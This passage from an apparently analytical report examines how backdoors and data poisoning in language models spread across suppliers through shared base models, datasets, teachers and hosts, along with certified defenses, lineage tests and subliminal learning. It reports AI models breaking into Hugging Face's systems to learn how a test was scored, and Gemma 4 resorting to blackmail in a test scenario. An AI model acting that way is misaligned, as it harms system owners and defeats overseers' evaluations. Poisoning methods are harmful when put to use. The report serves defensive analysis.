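One compromised supplier is enough to leak any secrets it can see, so adding suppliers raises the risk of a leak. The other models can't undo what it has already sent to an attacker. Voting carries the highest risk of a leak because every model has to see every question, whereas dividing the work among three suppliers can limit each to a third of the secrets. When one cause can compromise several suppliers at once, the chance of a leak is slightly lower, because some compromises that would have happened separately happen together.

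The company can avoid much of this added risk by limiting what each model can access. An open-weight model that runs on the company's own machines, without tools or a network connection, has no direct way to send data out. A second model that only reviews finished code doesn't need the command-line access that Haryati and Zychlinski's agent used to leak a password.

Wrong answers can be outvoted only if a program can tell when two answers agree. This is easy when models label messages as spam or not spam. It is much harder for code, because two correct programs for the same task rarely look alike. The company could run each program on the same tests and compare the results, but a program with a hidden security hole may pass every test that a secure one passes. The company would also need to protect the software that counts the votes, which Eckhardt and Lee assumed was perfect. A 0.1% chance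 of an attacker taking control of that software would nearly double the 0.12% risk.

For code, it is more practical to have one supplier's model write and another's review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's theory to this arrangement. Suppose the writing model puts a flaw into 5% of programs and the reviewing model misses 10% of flaws that come from elsewhere. If the two models were independent, 0.5% of programs would reach the company with an unnoticed flaw. If the reviewing model misses 30% of the writing model's flaws, the figure is 1.5%, or three times as high. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio for each pair of models, and again whenever either model changes. A different company name on the second model is weak evidence that the ratio is close to 1.

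This ratio is useful for ordinary defects, which a tester can collect or plant. It doesn't measure the risk from backdoors, because two models with the same backdoor could have a ratio of 1 on every test and still fail together when the trigger appears.

Ghanem also recommends checkers that aren't language models, such as programs that search code for known types of flaw. They weren't trained on the same text as the model that wrote the code, so they are unlikely to miss a flaw for the same reason. Each covers only the types of flaw its makers had in mind, and may miss a mistake in the rules about who can see which file. For the flaws it covers, such a tool may be a better check than a third language model, and it probably costs less.

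Extra suppliers help most against loss of service, because one working substitute is enough. The loss is also easy to notice, so the company will know to switch to its reserve model. But a company that has written its instructions and connected its tools for one model may find that another handles them badly, so it should test the substitute before the first supplier fails. The substitute also won't help if both suppliers rely on the same hosting service and that service goes down.

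### When an attacker chooses the fault

So far, this section has treated compromises as random, like hardware faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability is also a valid tool for security and that some basic lessons from reliability research carry over, including that the value of several defences depends on how independent they are. But an attacker can study the arrangement first, then target whichever part makes it easiest to defeat.

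To win a vote among three suppliers with nothing in common, an attacker has to compromise two of them and give both models the same trigger and the same wrong answer. If all three suppliers use the same dataset or base model, compromising that source might be enough. A sensible attacker will always choose the shared source when it is as easy to reach as any single supplier. For that attacker β is effectively 1, and voting leaves the risk at 2%.

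Unrelated attackers pose a much smaller threat to the vote. The 0.12% figure covers every case in which at least two suppliers are compromised, but two attackers working independently would rarely choose the same trigger. They might both use a common condition, such as access to a command line, which Haryati and Zychlinski used as their trigger. Even then, each model would probably try to send the stolen data to a different server, so neither command would get the two votes it needed, though the work might stop.

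If we leave out these harmless coincidences, almost all the remaining risk comes from shared sources and from attackers who deliberately compromise two suppliers. At β = 0.1, the risk from random compromises would be close to 0.20% instead of 0.30%, and it would be close to zero if the suppliers had nothing in common. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects very well against a careless or opportunistic attacker who has poisoned one model, but it may not protect at all against an attacker who has poisoned something all the suppliers use.

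β can also rise as suppliers improve their own security. Suppose that at first 1.8 points of each supplier's 2% risk are its own and 0.2 points are shared. If every supplier cuts its own part to 0.2 points and nobody secures the shared source, a single supplier's risk falls to 0.4%. That is a large improvement, but β is now 0.5, and a vote among three can only halve the risk that remains. Littlewood raised this possibility for ordinary faults, and found little hard evidence on whether the shared part shrinks along with the rest. With an attacker involved it seems more likely, because people who can no longer break into individual suppliers have a reason to look upstream.

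### A guarantee from separate training data

If models fail together because their training data overlaps, a developer can train several models on data that doesn't overlap. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this idea into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to exactly one of k groups, based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote. Adding or removing an example can change only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote.

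Suppose nine models judge whether a piece of code is safe, and seven vote "unsafe" while two vote "safe". Each poisoned example can at best turn one "unsafe" vote into a "safe" one. Two such examples would still leave a five-to-four majority for "unsafe", and it would take a third to reverse the answer. The developer therefore knows that no two poisoned examples could have changed this answer, whatever they contained. In general, an answer can withstand as many poisoned examples as half the gap in votes between the two leading options, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

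*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker has to poison training data to create them. It doesn't cover a dishonest supplier who edits the weights or the training code.

When Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, they could do so against only nine. The difference probably reflects how much data each task needs. Withstanding 500 added examples takes more than 1,000 voters, so each voter could train on fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. That is enough to learn something useful about digits, but photographs are harder to classify.

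*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by splitting the data more finely and using each piece to train several voters in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a training set of size N. If the conjecture is right, there may be little more to gain, because finite aggregation and the method it improved on are already within a constant factor of the best possible result when they use the most data-efficient way of learning.

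This is a problem for large language models, which need enormous amounts of data. To guarantee that the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 voting models, all in agreement. Splitting 11 trillion tokens among them would leave each with about 22 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which would be far less capable than one trained on all the data. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

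The guarantee also requires a fixed list of possible answers, which free text does not have. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to sorting texts into categories. It divided the words of each text among the voters, so that a short trigger would reach only a few of them. Models that write code could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every token in the program.

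Separate data can still help without a guarantee. The proof allows for the worst case, in which one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a voter, but 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor in any of the models that Souly and colleagues trained. If three suppliers had no data in common and an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly among them, each would collect about 83. The attacker would probably need around three times as many documents to poison all three suppliers, or twice as many if they could target just two. The gain is modest because writing 750 documents isn't much harder than writing 250, and it disappears if the suppliers collect the same pages, since all of them would then receive the original 250.

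Merging combines the weights of several suppliers' models into one, which should cost less than running them all. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) found that merging a backdoored language model with others of the same design cut the attack's success rate by about 75% on average. But a merged model has no vote that could reject a bad contribution. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) showed with image classifiers that an attacker who expects merging can prepare a backdoor that survives it, even if only one of the merged models is poisoned. Merging also works best on models fine-tuned from the same base, because the weights of unrelated models don't correspond. If that base has a backdoor and fine-tuning hasn't removed it, every merged model has it too, and averaging won't dilute it.

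## What do apparently separate suppliers have in common?

A company can't look up the shared fraction β for the suppliers it is considering, but it can try to find out which upstream sources they share. Brand names are little help, because two products with different names and prices may run on models derived from the same original.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement did not mention that it was built on another company's model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program on a local machine and saw that the identifier of the model Cursor was calling contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose backers include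 Alibaba and Tencent.

Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Moonshot said Cursor had permission to use the model through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Customers learned of the base model partly by luck, because Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception and Cursor quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

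Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for any one token. Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a changing state, and how efficiently they would run. These are sensible ways to choose a capable model, but none would reveal a hidden trigger.

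Cursor then continued pretraining, mostly on code, fine-tuned the model briefly on example tasks, and updated all its weights through large-scale reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share of the computing at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

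The shared fraction concerns sources of risk, which computing measures poorly, so these figures should not be read as a shared fraction of 25% or 15%. Every weight that Cursor took from Kimi K2.5 started at the value Moonshot gave it, and a backdoor can survive a developer's own training, as Zhan and colleagues found in much smaller models. None of the sources cited here reports a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but the case shows how little a customer might know about a model's origin.

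A new version of a model may add no diversity. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* states that the model, launched in May 2026, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. A company that kept the old version as a check on the new one would be comparing two models descended from Kimi K2.5.

Cursor may soon drop Kimi. It has told two US congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, also develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them. Cursor says it is training its next model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using the two companies' "combined data and training techniques". Switching to that model would remove the dependence on Moonshot, but a company that bought both it and Grok would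 have two products from one owner, probably trained on much of the same data.

### Few bases, many descendants

Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash are the three companies in a November 2026 investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, and DoorDash uses several models developed in China, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. The committees found that American companies already use such models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so their account of the danger calls for some caution, but their point about tracking fits what happened with Composer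 2.

A shared base model need not be Chinese. According to VentureBeat, Perplexity, CodeRabbit, Factory and Greptile were building Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super into their AI agents in March 2026. Factory sells coding agents, while CodeRabbit and Greptile sell automated code review. A company that uses Factory to write its code and Greptile to check it might therefore be relying on Nemotron for part of both jobs. The overlap might also be small, since a product can use several models for different tasks.

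Product makers tend to build on the same open models because few are good enough. VentureBeat argues that in early 2026 a company that wanted to retrain a very capable open model had few options outside China. Meta had delayed its largest model indefinitely, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models had 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters per token. The House committees also concluded that no American alternative was competitive at the price and performance customers wanted.

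*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the best picture of the whole market. It collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to the parent its uploader had declared, which produced family trees of fine-tuned models, adapters, compressed copies and merges. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children. Some chains of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

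The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 is a small example. Eighteen models were derived directly from IBM's, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but those two lines account for the other 128 of the tree's 146 derivatives. An attacker might therefore reach most of this family without compromising IBM, by tampering with the right volunteer's model before others built on it.

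Laufer and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of concentration. Their data contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned model and almost 120 million pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. Yet two fine-tuned models picked at random would share an immediate parent only about once in 150 tries, because there are so many small families.

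But buyers don't pick models at random. A company that wants a coding assistant looks at the most capable models for code, which are built on a much narrower choice of base models than the hub as a whole. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same release as separate families, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as unrelated although one developer made both. The hub has grown since their 2025 snapshot, and the most popular parent models may have changed.

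### Training data, teachers and contractors

Two models built on different base models may still have learned from the same web pages. DCLM, FineWeb and nearly all of Dolma 3 are drawn from one web archive, Common Crawl. A company that chose one supplier because it used DCLM and another because it used FineWeb would still be relying on that one archive, though differences in filtering might keep a particular poisoned page out of one of the datasets.

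The hub's records are little help in identifying the data used to train a model. Laufer and colleagues report that the dataset that uploaders name most often is "imagefolder", which is actually a general tool for loading a folder of pictures. The name doesn't show what the pictures were or where they came from.

Teacher models create links that may be even harder to see. The House committees claim that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, for which distillation is the usual method. If they are right about a particular model, a buyer who pairs it with the American model it learned from has two suppliers with a common source, and might not expect it. Nobody can count these cases reliably, because a developer that copied a competitor's outputs without permission has good reason to hide it. Distillation doesn't always involve another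 supplier. Cursor used a form of it in which the teacher was Composer 2.5 itself, with a short hint added to its input.

Contractors who write example answers, rate outputs or design training tasks may serve several developers at once. The House committees found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If those firms also work for American laboratories, a buyer that chose one American and one Chinese model to keep its suppliers independent could still have a contractor common to both. Even a small amount of data from that contractor could matter, since fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

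### Libraries, the hub and hosting

Far more suppliers share software libraries than share any one base model. Laufer and colleagues found that Hugging Face's transformers was the most common library on its hub. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many companies use diffusers, another Hugging Face library, in their automated build systems and deployed products.

A poisoned release of a shared library is more dangerous than a flaw in it. To exploit a flaw such as the ones in diffusers, an attacker still has to get each supplier to load a malicious file. A poisoned release would reach every supplier that installed the update, with no further work by the attacker. In the β model, only the poisoned release counts as a shared cause. The flaw raises each supplier's own risk by making separate compromises easier.

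An unusual amount depends on Hugging Face, which distributes the weights, maintains both libraries and stores the records of which model was derived from which. An attacker with enough access could in principle change a model and the record of its origin together.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intrusion generated more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend and exploited the way Hugging Face processed datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the models' main aim was apparently to learn how a test they were taking was scored. The magazine doesn't mention any altered model or dataset, but it also doesn't report a check that ruled this out. The intrusion is therefore evidence that an attacker can get deep into Hugging Face's systems, but not that anyone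 has poisoned models this way.

If an intruder altered a popular base model on the hub, copies downloaded and models derived from it before the change would still be clean. Anyone could then expose the change by comparing the new version with a trusted copy or checksum, provided somebody had kept one elsewhere. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, similarly advised companies to back up model weights as carefully as databases.

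Finally, apparently separate suppliers may rely on the same hosting company, even if their models have nothing else in common. The host can usually see the prompts and could change the model it serves. Cursor's customers had probably never considered Fireworks AI, which hosted Moonshot's model for Cursor.

### Disclosure and bills of materials

The easiest way to find these links is to ask each supplier for a *bill of materials*, a standard-format list of a product's components. It gives each component's version, origin and ideally a checksum, so that a program can search two suppliers' lists for matches. For an AI system, the components include the base model, adapters, datasets and libraries. A thorough bill also includes teacher models, contractors and hosting providers.

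A bill of materials for Composer 2, compiled from public information, would name Kimi K2.5 as the base model and Fireworks AI as the host. It would contain little about training data, because Cursor describes its own pretraining data only as a large mix dominated by code and can't list what Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on unless Moonshot discloses it. The bill would be enough to show that another product used the same base model, but probably not that a product with a different base had used the same web pages.

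Datasets with different names can also share a source. If one supplier lists FineWeb and another lists DCLM, a program comparing the names would find no match, even though both datasets come from Common Crawl. To compare the lists properly, the company has to trace each entry back until it reaches something with no further source or the records stop.

On the hub, records tend to get worse with each generation, and even basic facts don't pass reliably from a parent model to the models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated. The derived model also had a different licence from its parent in 15% of 320,065 recorded cases, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms.

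Even a few missing or wrong records of parent models can make a long chain hard to trace. If uploaders recorded 95% of parents correctly (an invented figure), a buyer could trace a whole chain of five links 77% of the time, but a chain of 40 only 13% of the time. Most chains are short, though. By Laufer and colleagues' counts, only about a fifth of fine-tuned models descend from another fine-tuned model, so a buyer needs only one correct entry to trace the rest to their base model.

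Asianet Newsable reports that the US administration is considering whether to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule would have covered Composer 2. It would not reveal that two products both relied on Nemotron, which matters just as much to a company that wants independent suppliers.

### Tests that infer a parent

When a supplier won't say where its model came from, or the buyer doubts the answer, the buyer may be able to find out with a test. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that needs no access to the weights. The tester gives each model questions with known answers and records the probability the model assigns to the words of each answer. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises these probabilities for that task, and models later derived from it keep much of the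 increase.

For a possible parent f, a model m and a task τ, the team calculates

δ_τ(f → m) = average over the examples of τ of [S_m − S_f]

where S is the average log-probability per word piece that a model gives to the correct answer. If f really is the parent, m should differ from it on one task only, the one used to make m. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on maths and then makes two children from it, one trained on law and one on medicine. Compared with the maths model, the law model is better at law and about the same at everything else. Compared with the medicine model, it is better at law but worse at medicine, which suggests that the medicine model is a sibling. The method scores every possible pair this way and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

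The team tested this on 25 trees built from three base models and seven tasks. With the original training examples as questions, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven models. That is a good result for a test that doesn't use the weights. But if errors were independent, the chance of tracing a model correctly through three generations would be only 0.74³, or 41%.

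The conditions were also favourable, because the tester knew every fine-tuning task, had every model in the tree and knew which one was the original. The method doesn't cover merged models, and its definition of fine-tuning leaves out reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether it would have identified Composer 2's parent. Most importantly, it assumes that the models belong to one family, but a company comparing suppliers wants to find out whether they do.

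An older and simpler test may suit such a company better. Model Provenance Testing (Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) compares the next words that two models predict and checks whether they agree more often than models known to be unrelated. It can't show which model was derived from the other, but a buyer hardly needs to know, because the two have a common source either way.

A tester who has both models' weights can look for more direct evidence that one was derived from the other. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and add the result to the weights the parent had before training. This creates an artificial model that represents what changed between parent and child. If the two models are related in this way, the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge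 in the artificial model should together match the parent's.

Shang and colleagues report that this works reliably for image classifiers, image generators and language models, even after attempts to disguise a stolen model. Their theorem shows that a true child must pass the test, but it doesn't rule out other models passing too. They designed the test for an owner who suspects theft and can go to court to obtain the other side's weights. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't do that, and even the test based on probabilities needs numbers that a supplier may withhold.

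A lineage test, which checks whether one model was derived from another, cannot establish whether two models learned from the same poisoned data. If two developers train separate models from scratch on the same web pages, neither model is derived from the other, and a perfect lineage test would correctly classify them as unrelated. Shang and colleagues treat similarity from overlapping training data as a source of confusion that a good lineage test should ignore. A buyer, however, should probably treat any unexplained similarity between two suppliers' models as a reason to ask more questions. The next section considers whether a poison would actually pass along such a link.

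### Three suppliers that turn out to be two

Suppose the company with the coding assistant is considering three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and plans to let their models vote on whether a piece of code is safe. Alder says it uses an open-weight model called K. Birch advertises its own model, but its bill of materials lists a fine-tuned model whose hub page identifies K as its parent. Cedar runs a closed model and says it trained the model from scratch.

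| Dependency | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | K | K, through a fine-tuned copy | Its own | 2 |
| Web text | Whatever K's developer used | Whatever K's developer used | Common Crawl | 1 or 2 |
| Data contractor | L | M | Its own staff | 3 |
| Source of the weights | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own servers | 2 |
| Cloud host | P | Q | P | 2 |

In a majority vote, Alder and Birch could outvote Cedar, so whoever controls K could decide the result. The company would do better to count Alder and Birch as one supplier and stop for a human check whenever Cedar disagrees with them. This still depends on Cedar being truthful about its base model, and no outside test is likely to confirm that. It also gives little protection if K's developer used Common Crawl too.

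The suppliers fall into different groups when the risk is loss of service. If host P failed, Alder and Cedar would both stop, but Birch would keep running. Birch is therefore the best backup for Alder, even though it is the worst choice for checking Alder's work.

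## Can one poisoned source affect the models of several suppliers?

Two suppliers can depend on the same poisoned source without ending up with the same backdoor, because one of them may filter out the poison or train the behaviour away. How likely this is depends on whether the source they share is a base model, a set of documents or a teacher model.

### A shared base model

Suppose again that Alder and Birch both build on K, and that K has a backdoor. Their models both start from K's weights, so they inherit the same trigger. If the company uses Alder's model to write code and Birch's to review it, an attacker who puts the trigger in a code comment can activate the backdoor in both models, because both read the file.

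Each supplier's training may leave a different amount of the backdoor behind. When Zhan and colleagues gave three backdoored models the same clean fine-tuning, the attack still worked between 7% and 20% of the time, and suppliers who train on different data would probably differ more. Training can also make a backdoor more active. In one case, poisoned models began to issue malicious commands reliably only after they had learned the format that agents use. If a supplier of coding agents and a supplier of chat assistants started from the same poisoned base model, the backdoor might therefore be active in the coding agents and mostly dormant in the chat assistants.

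A backdoor can fade irregularly. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor in one model faded faster at first than in another, but after 3,000 steps the first model was switching languages more often than the second. They had only three such curves and drew no conclusion about the cause. They also varied the poison and kept the cleaning the same, whereas suppliers that share a base model would start with the same poison and apply different cleaning.

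These differences give the company a chance to notice the backdoor by comparing the two models' answers. Suppose the backdoor still works on 20% of triggered prompts in Alder's model and on 7% in Birch's. If the models misbehave independently, both do so on 1.4% of triggered prompts and exactly one does on 24%. The comparison would then expose about 95% of the prompts on which at least one model misbehaves, provided the company can tell when two answers disagree. If Birch's model misbehaves only on prompts where Alder's does too, that share falls to 65%. If K's developer had built the backdoor to survive retraining, and it worked on 76% of triggered prompts in each model, the share would be only about 39%, even if the models misbehaved independently.

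Even so, if a trigger appears in one prompt out of 1,000, the two models would misbehave together about 1,000 times as often as two with unrelated triggers.

### The same documents in separate training runs

Suppliers who train their own base models avoid this problem, but they may have collected the same poisoned pages. The pretraining results of Souly and colleagues suggest that poison which takes hold in one model would probably take hold in another, because chance differences between training runs hardly mattered. All 24 of their models with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, whatever their size, amount of clean text and random seed, and none of the 24 with 100 did. If each run with 250 had had an even chance of learning the backdoor, the probability of all 24 learning it would have been about 1 in 17 million.

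In the language-switching experiments, strings that resembled the trigger but weren't identical to it also rarely set off the backdoors. Two suppliers' models that learned from the same documents would therefore probably respond to exactly the same string, and a tester who tried only similar strings would see nothing unusual in either model.

If three suppliers trained on the same archive without filtering it, and it contained enough of these documents, β would be close to 1 for this kind of attack.

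Real developers filter their data, though, and in different ways. Some rewrite web text before training, which would probably destroy random gibberish. Developers also remove duplicates, but the documents in this experiment might have survived that because each had a different opening and different random tokens, and they shared only the trigger. Developers use different proportions of web pages, code and books, so a poisoned page can be in one training set and missing from another. Training on clean data after the poison can also weaken a backdoor, and developers do this for different lengths of time.

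Suppose three developers filter their data differently and keep 60%, 30% and 5% of an attacker's documents, and that a model needs 250 of them to learn the backdoor. An attacker who plants 1,000 documents gets 600, 300 and 50 of them into the three training sets and backdoors two models. With 5,000, even the strictest developer keeps 250, and all three models have the backdoor. Different filters therefore protect well against an attacker who writes barely enough documents, but poorly against one who can automate the writing, unless at least one filter removes nearly everything.

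A direct test would run one poisoned crawl through several developers' own pipelines and train a model on each result. Souly and colleagues used a single pipeline and put the poison straight into the training data, while Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survived one set of filters. We can therefore only infer from these two results that backdoors would be correlated across real suppliers. The inference seems sound for simple backdoors, but the size of the correlation is unknown.

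### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Two suppliers might use separate base models and web data but still train their models on the same teacher's answers. This looks fairly safe at first, because if the distillation prompts never contain a backdoored teacher's trigger, the student sees only normal answers. A student that merely imitated those answers would have no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

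In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this when they described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues explain the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences, without telling it anything about owls. Finally they ask the student many versions of the question "What is your favourite animal?"

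The student model often names the owl. When Feng and colleagues used a teacher model that favored cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time after training on 25,800 number sequences. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering the data for mentions of cats or owls cannot help, because it contains none.

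### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains on the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's change (described in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

The core of the argument takes one step of training. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let d be the small change that training then made to the teacher. Choose any inputs at all, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight moves slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the original model's by about Jd. The student still has the original weights, so this is also the gap between student and teacher. One step of gradient descent that reduces the squared gap changes the student's weights by

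Δ = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves the teacher's way, multiply this change by d:

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs and the student stays put. If d was a training step that made the teacher favour owls, the student's step will also, to a first approximation, make it favour owls or leave it as it was. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs being about owls, so they can be numbers.

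The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. Suppose each model has two weights, and training raised the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.1. If raising either weight by one raises some output by one, the teacher's output goes up by 0.4, and a student with the same starting weights raises both to match that output. For a student with different starting weights, raising the first weight might lower the output. To close the same gap, it would lower the first weight and raise the second, which on balance moves it away from the teacher. If the two models have different designs, their weights don't correspond.

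*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first step near the shared start. Real distillation takes many steps, and the more the teacher has changed, the less of that change the student may recover. The theorem also does not strictly apply to the usual number experiments, because a prompt causes the teacher's preference without changing the teacher's weights.

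It also shows only that shared starting weights are enough for transfer under certain conditions, not that transfer needs them. But Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which made it plausible that transfer does need them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends that claim by treating the connection between a preference and the numbers as an arbitrary product of the model's starting weights. On this view, a student with different starting weights would lack the connections from those numbers back to owls, so a supplier that used a different base model could train it on a compromised teacher's outputs without passing on the teacher's hidden traits.

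### Transfer between different base models

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden preferences passed between model families through ordinary-looking text, survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, and could be tied to a trigger.

Other researchers doubt that this is the same phenomenon. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the text keeps faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading it. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) suggests that filters for references to Britain might miss a mention of rain or of fish and chips. If so, the students learned from very weak clues in the text's meaning, which any capable model could pick up, rather than from a quirk of shared weights. A better filter would then have more chance of working, but using a different base model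 would protect a supplier less.

Conmy also found that traits nobody had planted could pass between model families in ordinary distillation. Google's Gemma 4 almost always resorted to blackmail in a test scenario that allowed it. Conmy fine-tuned two other models on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts. The blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which Factory and Greptile were adopting, rose from about 5% of trials to 26%, while that of a Qwen base model stayed at 0 to 1%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

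Another of these experiments used a Qwen teacher that denied facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. After training on its answers, a small Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%. A filter had already removed the answers it flagged as sensitive about China, but it flagged only four out of 20,000. Adding 660 prompts on the subject, with honest answers from a different teacher, reduced the figure to about 5%. That repair worked because Conmy knew which behaviour to look for, and a supplier with an unknown backdoor in its teacher would not.

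Tang and colleagues went back to number sequences, which contain much less meaning for a student to learn from. They used small base models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, whose training histories are public. For each pairing, they counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. The last column of the table covers only these students.

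| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
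| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first row gives combined results for Pythia only. For OLMo, the corresponding figures for a shared model were 86% and 9.6 points.

Transfer between Pythia and OLMo is statistically significant but weak. The team counted 774 students above every control, where chance would rarely have produced more than 229. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general command of language had got worse. In these small models, using a different base removes most subliminal learning from numbers, but not all of it, as people first thought.

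When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its text, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Part of this transfer was hardly hidden, because the probabilities the student learned to match included those for the animal's name. When the team left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one. This kind of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities and a compatible tokenizer, so it is a concern mainly for suppliers whose models learn from the same open-weight teacher, and less for those who copy the answers of a closed one.

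### Is subliminal learning a side effect of adapters?

A separate dispute is about how the student trains. Most of the experiments train it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to make an adapter. A number called the rank limits how complex the adapter's changes to the model can be.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. When the teacher loved wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw no transfer in three fully fine-tuned models from different families.

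Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. They trained one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. In tests, it mentioned wolves 98% of the time with the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 1% with Qwen's default prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

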